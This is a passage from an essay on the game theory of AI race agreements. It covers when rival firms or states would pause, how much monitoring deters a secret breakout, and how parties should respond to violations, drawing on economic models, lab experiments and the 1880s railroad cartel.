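In the standard repeated game, every period starts from the same conditions. But AI capabilities accumulate, and the danger from them may too. Fudenberg and Koh modeled both in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) and asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses its development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that the firms cannot change. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits.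 The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold, and if the firms pause, it remains until the threshold catches up.

Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its own profits by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, advancing together exactly as fast as the threshold, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but the firms run no risk.

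The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold exactly as valuable to the firms as it is under the true hazard, which may rise as they race. They first consider strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and find three regions:

- **Only racing.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing together is worth more to the firms than the safety they give up. Both prefer a joint race to joint pacing, as in a deadlock.
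- **Racing or pacing.** Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both firms prefer to pace together. Racing is still an equilibrium as well, because a firm that slows down alone gives ground to a rival that keeps going.
- **Only pacing.** Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because the escape from danger is worth more than the lost ground.

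One of the paper's examples sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.0, and assumes an effective hazard of 0.9. Relative to their current profits, two tied firms get 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.345 from racing. But if a slightly stronger firm slows until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the stronger firm gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced immediately. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though neither wants to.

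The lower boundary also shows how much danger firms would accept for profit. If racing together made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, pacing would become an equilibrium only once the effective hazard reached 0.2, or about an 18 per cent chance of disaster in a year. Firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to others.

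Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even as the rate of safety progress approaches the firms' maximum speed. Patience helps only if the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worse dangers later on. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience does not change when pacing or racing is an equilibrium, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

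Whether firms pace themselves also depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may advance a little further before waiting. Once the two are level, they pause if safety is still behind, then follow the threshold together when it catches up. But if safety is very far behind, the firms race on, because by waiting they would lose so much growth and be exposed to danger for so long. An agreement to pace may therefore fail because the parties made it too late.

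Fudenberg and Koh then let strategies depend on past conduct, so that a firm can threaten to race forever if its rival stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat is credible, and it sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every level of capability they would reach. The temptation ratio does not matter, because each firm sees the other's speed at once and can respond before a cheater gains anything.

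However, a firm can hide its progress by keeping new models internal for some time before deploying them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, during which a model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival can then race too, but it can never close the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

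When the effective hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag. At intermediate hazards it survives up to a maximum lag, and at high hazards it survives any lag. With the growth rates of the earlier example, the paper's discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 time units, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.7, the maximum falls to about 0.20. Firms therefore need to see what their rivals are doing sooner when they have less to fear from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

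Fudenberg and Koh's model describes commercial competition better than a contest for sole control. In the model, a leading firm earns more than its rival but can never shut the rival out, so w is effectively zero. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That is plausible if AI gives the leader a large but limited advantage, but much less plausible if the first superintelligence would end the contest.

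### What people do in repeated games

Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to the future as the theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In most of the experiments, pairs of subjects played a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, the game continued with a known probability, which served as the discount factor. For comparison, some subjects played only single rounds. Everyone played again with new partners, which gave them experience with the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette ran many of these experiments themselves, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

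Experienced subjects cooperated more when the prospect of future rounds could make it worthwhile. In the first round of their seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated where the temptation ratio allowed cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it did not. But cooperation was far from universal, and the rate varied greatly with how much a player lost by trusting the wrong partner. In games that continued with a probability of 0.875, 86 per cent cooperated at first in one condition. Only about a third did in another, where the loss from being cheated was about ten times as large relative to the gains from cooperation.

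A stricter threshold predicts behaviour somewhat better. It requires that a player would still cooperate if it thought its partner equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always to defect. With Gan's payoffs, δ must then be at least 0.42 instead of 0.318. In the pooled data, 56 per cent of subjects cooperated at the start of their seventh game where this condition held, compared with 16 per cent where it failed. Cooperation became common only well above the minimum needed for an equilibrium, so an AI agreement that barely meets that minimum would probably be fragile.

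Practice mattered a great deal. For payoffs fairly close to Gan's, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often subjects would cooperate in the first round of a game:

| Probability that the game continues | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners responded only weakly to the prospect of future rounds. Subjects also learned from their partners, and were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. Governments would get no practice rounds with superintelligence, although they have long experience of bargaining with one another over other issues.

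Cooperation in these games seems to come mostly from self-interest. In one of the studies, most subjects said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. Generosity in a separate task did not predict who would cooperate in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. This supports the claim that rivals can cooperate without goodwill.

Imperfect information about rivals' choices weakens cooperation but does not rule it out. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, argues that repetition cannot sustain restraint in AI because it requires patient players, infinite repetition and perfectly observable actions. The last two requirements are too strict. In theory, repetition need not be infinite if the players do not know when it will end. Many subjects also cooperated in experiments that gave them only a noisy signal of what their partner had done. In some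 of those experiments they found it hard to keep cooperating until the end, and in one, both cooperation and earnings fell as the noise increased.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed an experiment that resembles an AI race more closely. Two people play rival companies. In each round they choose safe or unsafe development, and they see each other's choice only after both have decided. A safe choice adds 1 to a company's progress, while an unsafe one adds 1.5 and pays more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

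The company that has made more progress wins a prize of 100, or the two share it if they tie. A winner then risks losing everything it has earned, with a probability that depends on how often it chose unsafe development. The maximum risk is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the condition. The loser faces no such risk, even if it chose unsafe development.

A mathematical model of how strategies spread predicted that players in the 10 per cent condition would mostly develop unsafely throughout. At 60 per cent they would start unsafely and then copy their rival, and at 90 per cent they would start safely and then copy. But *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include Domingos and Han, reports that the planned comparison of the 60 and 90 per cent conditions found no clear difference in human behaviour. Exploratory analysis linked a player's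 unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, to whether the player was ahead or behind, and to the player's own first move. These links suggest that early choices shape the rest of a race, but they need confirmation.

The experiment's rules may help explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize, and even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. Real developers might not be able to gain a decisive lead with so little risk. The experiment also put only the winner at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could destroy both sides.

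Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game and added races with up to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but failed to track the race or calculate expected payoffs. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or just changing the labels it used for its answers, could alter its later choices. The seven models also differed in how they responded to risk and to their rivals, even when they chose unsafe development about equally often overall. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. These results are stronger evidence of the difficulty of using language models as stand-ins for people than of how rivals behave in a race.

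None of these experiments can show what governments would do. The subjects were individuals playing for small sums, and the experimenters set the payoffs and the chance of another round, and usually told subjects both. A government has to guess its rival's payoffs and the chance that the contest will continue. It may also change its policy after an election, or promise restraint while one of its agencies undermines that promise. In the standard experiments, a cheated subject lost some money and could retaliate in the next round. The laboratory evidence is therefore most relevant to AI agreements whose parties could survive a violation and still respond.

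## How much monitoring does an agreement need?

An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk, which can be far less than it would take to catch every violation. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance that wins a decisive position before the others can respond. Where a breakout is possible, punishment has to start before the advance succeeds. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the last moment at which a response would still work.

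Suppose the two countries in Gan's game have agreed to hold back, and one of them considers a breakout. With probability q, inspectors find it within the response window. The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the payoff from mutual racing, P = 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets T = 3.2. Keeping the agreement yields R = 2.5, so cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), or q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

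A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is therefore enough. This fraction is the temptation ratio, which also determined how much weight a party must give to the future in the repeated game.

At this threshold, a country that attempts a breakout still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The attempt brings no gain on average only because failure lowers the country's payoff by 1.5, while success raises it by 0.7. This gives little protection if one side has misjudged its rival's payoffs. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 to the rival instead of 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, the chance of detection would have to be 50 per cent to deter it.

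### What deterrence costs

Gan assumes that inspectors find a breakout at a constant average rate of m per month. The chance that they find it within a response window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32 per cent when mw = 0.383, so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, but the chance of finding it within the first 12 months would be high enough to deter it.

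Monitoring also costs each country 27m in the example. A country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with mutual racing, so it will not sign an agreement whose monitoring costs more than that. This sets an upper limit:

m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/w is no more than 0.0556, so the response window, w, must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. If the window is shorter, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

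The upper limit also rules out much stronger protection. Even if the countries spent everything they gain from the agreement on monitoring, they would have only a 49 per cent chance of detecting a breakout within 12 months. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings per month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain.

### Why time runs out

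The response window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply fully. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind the leader and cheats as soon as the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the capability at which the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. Gan takes the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and infers the 81 per cent from them.

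Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips, which they use to serve customers and to do safety research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns. A follower that starts to cheat in month 24 therefore has four times the research capacity it had at the start and catches up in 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters because extra chips do not make the leader's ideas spread any faster.

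| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing yields 1.0, so the agreement is still barely worth keeping in month 18 but not in month 24. The window reaches the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9, after which neither country will pay for enough monitoring. The leader's visible advantage has not changed by then, so governments that track only the capability gap would miss the danger. In Powell's account of war, a bargain fails because one side is growing stronger than the other, whereas here neither side grows stronger and only the time needed to erase the lead has changed.

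### What moves the date

Plan A calls for a five-year pause, so a limit of 18.9 months would be a serious problem for it. But Gan's variations show that this figure depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 or later |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
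| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | Cannot start |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months. The agreement then holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. The game stops applying at that point because the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower's window even on the first day.

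Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research and closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would not pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but they could at half the price.

If the rivals are exactly equal, a cheater moves ahead immediately, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the race. A cheater needs 12 months to build a 12-month lead at the beginning of the pause and less time as computing power grows, so cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If any lead at all were decisive, no finite amount of monitoring would be enough.

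A matched safety research term commits the follower, which normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate, to keep up for as long as both countries comply. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe with a full 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of 32 per cent before rounding. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game. R rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and gives each country more to spend on monitoring. The detection threshold falls to about 27 per cent and the critical window to 5.44 months. The countries would also have to verify the safety research, but the term still extends cooperation as long as this adds less than about 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

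### What the dates assume

The monitoring price of 27 and Gan's payoffs are both illustrative, so the calculation is more useful for showing the effect of each change than for predicting when a real agreement would end.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If inspectors wrongly accused a compliant country 10 per cent of the time, and each false accusation set off a race, countries would gain less from complying. The chance of catching a real cheater would then have to rise from 32 to about 39 per cent. The false accusations would also eliminate a tenth of the gain from cooperation.

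The game covers a single review period, and the contest ends when that period does. Repeated reviews could make cooperation easier, since a cheater would also risk losing the other country's future restraint. But they could make it harder if both countries can foresee that the agreement will stop being worthwhile in month 18.9. Each would then have a reason to break it before the other does, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

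Gan also assumes that the leader has lost its position once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. In his simulation, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower moves ahead, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if it can use its temporary lead before then. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

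Finally, detection deters cheating only if the other country would restart the race in response. Under the AI Futures Project's higher risk estimates, the race becomes a game of chicken, so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart it isn't credible for the first 6.1 months. Even after that, monitoring at the original price supports an agreement only until month 10.4. If Gan uses a lower estimate, a 28 per cent risk from racing, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the agreement lasts only 0.1 months because the countries gain too little from restraint to justify paying for monitoring.

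### When inspections reveal too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this expense negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. If that is also true of AI, the cost of inspections would not end a pause. They think the real obstacle is the information inspectors gain.

In one model of arms control, one state can build weapons in secret and another tries to prevent it. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. Monitoring must be intrusive enough that secret arming is likely to be discovered and punished, which sets a minimum level of openness. But inspectors who enter a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, their government will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement, which sets a maximum. When the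 minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. This holds even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. It would lose nothing by signing, and both would save the cost of an arms race. Because both would be better off, an agreement would still be possible if monitoring were slightly imperfect.

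Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between transparency and security in three settings. In the 1990s, for example, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces because the inspections could have helped American efforts to overthrow him, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The three cases are important because their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending resulted from this conflict. Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often the conflict prevents agreements in general.

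The conflict is worst when a banned activity looks like a permitted one and takes place close to other secrets. AI development has both problems. The same chips can serve customers, support safety research or train a more capable model, so inspectors may have to look closely to tell which they are doing. The data centre may also hold secrets such as the models and the methods used to train them. However, inspecting a commercial data centre exposes fewer military secrets than inspecting a weapons factory.

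In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread would lengthen the follower's catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 to 14.9 months. Inspections that leaked those ideas would have the opposite effect and shorten the response window they were meant to protect. States could ask a third party to inspect and report only whether each side complies, but Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspector to be impartial and discreet.

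### Knowing who is ahead

Inspectors may also reveal how capable each side is, which affects how much risk the sides take when they race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that trade safety for speed in developing a powerful military technology, where a disaster would affect all of them. It compares races in which information about capabilities is unknown, private or public. Earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues suggested that such information makes a race more dangerous, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can also make a race safer. States that discover a large gap in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut safety.

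Cutting safety is about five times as tempting when rivals are level as when one of them already has a 95 per cent chance of winning. This assumes that a state's chance of winning, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as its lead grows. The benefit of cutting safety to move slightly faster is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in a level race and 0.0475 in the lopsided one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In the example, greater decisiveness makes the curve steeper in the middle. Publishing capabilities is therefore riskiest when rivals are close and believe, as many supporters of an AI race do, that the winner will take everything.

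An agreement cannot simply keep capabilities secret, though, because the parties need to know the gap between their capabilities, and each other's computing power, to work out how long a breakout would take and how much monitoring they need. A partial solution is to tell governments whether the response window is long enough without publishing detailed test results, but a government might reasonably refuse to rely on an assessment it could not check.

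### When faster news makes firms wait

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Racing to Ruin* how quickly firms in this position need to learn that a rival has stopped. In their model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Profits and disasters work much as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, except that the risk ends as soon as both firms have stopped.

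If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. At that point, the growth in a firm's own profits no longer outweighs the danger. A firm can safely stop there, since its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

The outcome can change when a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one example, this happens only when the delay averages more than 15 time units, even though a race lasts just one unit on average before it ends in disaster. The limit is so high because the firms have so much to gain from stopping that even a small chance of a timely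 response justifies it.

With faster monitoring, both firms eventually stop, but each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may continue a little past the safe point. If the danger and the competitive losses both stay within bounds, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion as the monitoring delay gets shorter.

All this assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that will never stop, and in that case faster monitoring can make matters worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, but now each firm thinks there is only an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Payoffs are relative to current profits. In the second and third columns a rational rival stops now, in the fourth it stops only after learning that the firm has stopped, and in the last it keeps racing.

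| Average delay before news arrives | Stop at the same time as the rival | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 time units | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 time unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 time units | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news takes four units of time to arrive, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so rational firms can agree to stop together. If the delay is only one unit, each firm does better by waiting for the other to stop, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race to disaster. A firm is better off stopping first only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units.

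Even then, at a delay of 0.5 units, the result guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 90 per cent. With instant news the limit falls to about 30 per cent, and lowering it much further would require more trust. These numbers come from an extreme example, but it is plausible that better monitoring makes it safer both to go first and to let somebody else go first.

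A real AI pause would be easier to reverse than a stop in this model, and Gan's approach relies entirely on the threat to restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect that such threats could lead firms to stop earlier, but could also keep them racing past the point where they would have stopped if they could not restart. They are still working on the case where firms can restart.

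## How should the parties answer a violation?

The parties should answer a violation firmly enough that cheating brings no advantage, but in a way that lets them return to mutual restraint, because some apparent violations will be accidents or false alarms. Permanent retaliation deters cheating well, but it would let a single mistake end the agreement.

### Tit for tat when somebody errs

Tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move, deters cheating because the cheater must cooperate for a period while the other side does not before mutual cooperation can resume. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that this returns the cheater's extra gain to the injured party.

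If each party copies the other's last move, an accidental violation can start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose a rogue laboratory in B breaks the agreement for one period. In the next period, A retaliates while B copies A's earlier restraint. B then retaliates against A's retaliation, and the two countries take turns racing. In Gan's game, this gives each an average payoff of 1.9 instead of 2.5. Only another error can interrupt this pattern, and it might either restore mutual restraint or set both countries racing until a further error occurs.

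In the long run, the countries spend a quarter of their time in mutual restraint, half of it taking turns and a quarter in mutual racing. Each holds back in only half of its moves, and its average payoff is

(2.5 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 1.0)/4 = 1.825.

Making errors rarer does not raise this long-run average, although it delays the decline. If each country errs in 1 per cent of its moves, the first error comes after about 50 periods on average.

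### How much to forgive

One remedy is to retaliate only after two violations in a row. But a rival that understood this rule could race every second period without punishment and average 2.85. Generous tit for tat avoids the problem by forgiving violations at random, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains. The rival then cannot predict which violations will go unpunished.

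Per Molander, and later Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, worked out how generous a player can afford to be. If the players are very patient and errors are rare, the highest safe probability of forgiving a defection, q, is the smaller of two numbers:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

A party that races once and then returns to restraint gains T − R, but it loses R − S in the next period if its rival retaliates. If the rival forgives with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q)(R − S), and the party gains nothing overall as long as this is at least T − R. The rival can therefore deter a single violation by keeping q at or below 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). With Gan's payoffs, this limit is 1 − 0.7/1.9, or about 63 per cent.

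The expression (R − P)/(T − P) is the highest value of q that still deters a party from always racing. Such a party gets T whenever its rival forgives and P whenever its rival retaliates, and its average must not exceed R. This limit is 1.5/2.2, or about 68 per cent, which is 1 minus the temptation ratio. The other limit is lower, so the parties can forgive up to about 63 per cent of defections.

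A little forgiveness raises the average payoff for both countries. If both forgive at this rate and err in 1 per cent of their moves, each averages about 2.48, compared with 1.825 under ordinary tit for tat. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two players using generous strategies of a broad class will always return to mutual cooperation if they make no further errors. Tit for tat and the grim trigger do not guarantee this return.

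Impatient parties can safely forgive a smaller share of violations, because they give less weight to future retaliation. That share falls to 59 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9, to 26 per cent at 0.5 and to zero at 0.37.

Forgiveness also weakens the deterrence that monitoring provides. In the breakout game, the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance of a response must be at least 32 per cent. If inspectors find only half of all breakouts in time, the injured country must respond to at least 64 per cent of their findings. Random forgiveness therefore suits small violations that the injured party can survive, such as a training run slightly above an agreed limit, but makes little sense for a violation that could decide the contest.

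### Breakdowns that nobody caused

Another way to recover from an error is for both sides to race for a short time and then stop together. This happens under win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If B races by accident, B's payoff is good and A's is bad, so both race in the next period. Both then do badly and return to restraint.

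*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed why an agreement may need temporary breakdowns of this kind. In its model, the firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreed output.

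If the rule works, no firm ever cheats, because overproducing would raise the chance of a costly price war. Price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand is to blame, since each can work out that cheating would have been unprofitable for the others. They have to carry out the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, overproducing would carry no penalty and each firm would start to cheat.

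We can apply the same rule to an AI pause. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in 10 per cent of periods when both countries comply and in 50 per cent when one cheats. After every alarm, both countries race for a fixed time. With a discount factor of 0.9, two periods of racing are enough to deter cheating, but one is not. The agreement then breaks down after ten periods on average even if nobody cheats, and the countries spend a sixth of their time racing. Each country's average payoff is 2.25, compared with 1.0 from permanent racing. If inspectors halve the rate of false alarms, the average rises to 2.36.

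Green and Porter add that a cartel may do best to set its output limits a little looser than a monopolist would. The firms give up some profit in good times, but they have less reason to cheat, so they need fewer or shorter price wars. The parties to an AI agreement might also gain from permitting slightly more development than they would choose if they trusted one another completely.

### The railroad cartel

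Green and Porter thought their model fit the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Cartels were still legal, and this one openly set freight rates and gave each railroad a share of the traffic. Its organizer, Albert Fink, collected detailed figures on each railroad's shipments, but the official rates did not reveal secret discounts.

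*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) tests whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the railroad cartel's prices and shipments. It rejects this explanation in favour of one in which the railroads switched between cooperation and competition. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that, by Porter's estimates, the cartel was stable in 246 of 328 weeks. It held throughout 1880 and 1883 but for only half of 1881 and 1885. The railroads thus returned to cooperation after several breakdowns, and charged substantially higher prices when they cooperated.

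Porter's test could not show whether the breakdowns began without cheating. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) found some support for Green and Porter's theory, since the price wars came in continuous stretches and tended to follow unexpectedly low demand. But Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, describe the link to low demand as only marginally significant and the triggers as too weak to deter cheating. Ellison also found signs of some secret price cuts. Mariuzzo and Walsh trace the breakdowns to unexpected movements in New York grain prices and find no sign that unusual changes in the railroads' market shares were responsible. Their result fits the theory better. The cartel is therefore good evidence that an agreement can survive repeated breakdowns, but weaker evidence that the breakdowns deterred cheating.

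A price war cost the railroads money, but a breakdown in an AI agreement could be far worse. In Gan's example, each period of mutual racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two periods of racing carry a 64 per cent risk, compared with 19 per cent for two periods of restraint. The parties to an AI pause would therefore have strong reasons to look for a punishment less dangerous than racing.

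### Punishments that hurt the punisher

A threat deters only if the injured party would carry it out. Gan works out when a country would restart its AI programme after discovering a breakout. In his example, restarting recovers half of the strategic control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. From this he subtracts 0.6 for the added burden of restarting rather than waiting, and 0.2 for a 20-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing survival, which is valued at 1. The country is 0.4 better off restarting than waiting, so its threat is credible if it has no other options.

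But the two countries could also talk. The cheater can offer to stop if the injured country overlooks the violation. The injured country would gain by accepting, since each country would get 2.5 from restoring mutual restraint and only 1.0 from racing. If both expect such an offer to succeed, the original threat won't deter cheating. Green and Porter's price wars face the same difficulty. A firm doesn't gain by leaving a price war on its own, but all the firms would gain by agreeing to end it early.

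A punishment can survive renegotiation if the injured party benefits from it. In Gan's game, the cheater could hold back for one period while the injured country advances, and then both return to restraint. The injured country gets 3.2 during that period, so it has no reason to settle for the 2.5 it would get by forgiving at once. The cheater gets only 0.6, but accepting the punishment is better for it than permanent racing if its discount factor is at least 0.21. The punishment deters a one-period violation if the discount factor is at least 0.37, the same threshold as under tit for tat.

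Letting the injured country race would still carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe in this example. The cheater could compensate that country more safely by switching off some of its own chips, sharing safety research or paying for extra inspections.

### Choosing a response

Resuming development is the most direct answer to a breakout, because it can stop the cheater from gaining a decisive lead. It would be a reckless response to a late report or a small excess of computing power. A government can prepare for a restart, for example by reserving chips and assembling staff, without training a new model. It can then restart sooner once it decides to, so it can use more of the response window to find out what happened.

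Graduated sanctions start small and grow with the seriousness and number of violations. They are more credible than a return to racing because they harm the punisher less, and they give a party the chance to correct a mistake. They must still outweigh the gain from cheating, after allowing for the chance that inspectors miss it. A rival might commit many violations, each too small to provoke a serious response, so the parties should consider violations together when they set a penalty.

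A light first penalty would not deter a breakout. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong if AI could give one side a decisive advantage, and might have to respond to quite small deviations. They find few concrete proposals for such enforcement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

Trade penalties, which the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also used, let a government punish a violation without increasing the danger from AI. Stopping chip exports also slows the violator's growth in computing power, which gives the injured country more time to respond. But it costs the exporter sales and encourages the buyer to make its own chips. A government also cannot threaten to stop exports it has already banned for other reasons.

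A suspension clause lets an injured party stop performing certain duties while the rest of the agreement remains in force. The parties decide in advance what a fair response would be, so the violator has less reason to treat that response as a new violation and retaliate. This helps prevent the cycle of retaliation that an error sets off under tit for tat. The clause needs strict conditions, though, or a party that wants to race can use a minor violation as an excuse. Some AI companies have written themselves looser clauses that let them weaken their safeguards if a rival weakens its own.

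Publicizing a violation takes little effort, but it works only if the violator cares what others think. A public accusation may reveal how the accuser obtained its information. It can also make a government less willing to admit a mistake, so it is usually better to ask for an explanation in private first.

### Deterrence by sabotage

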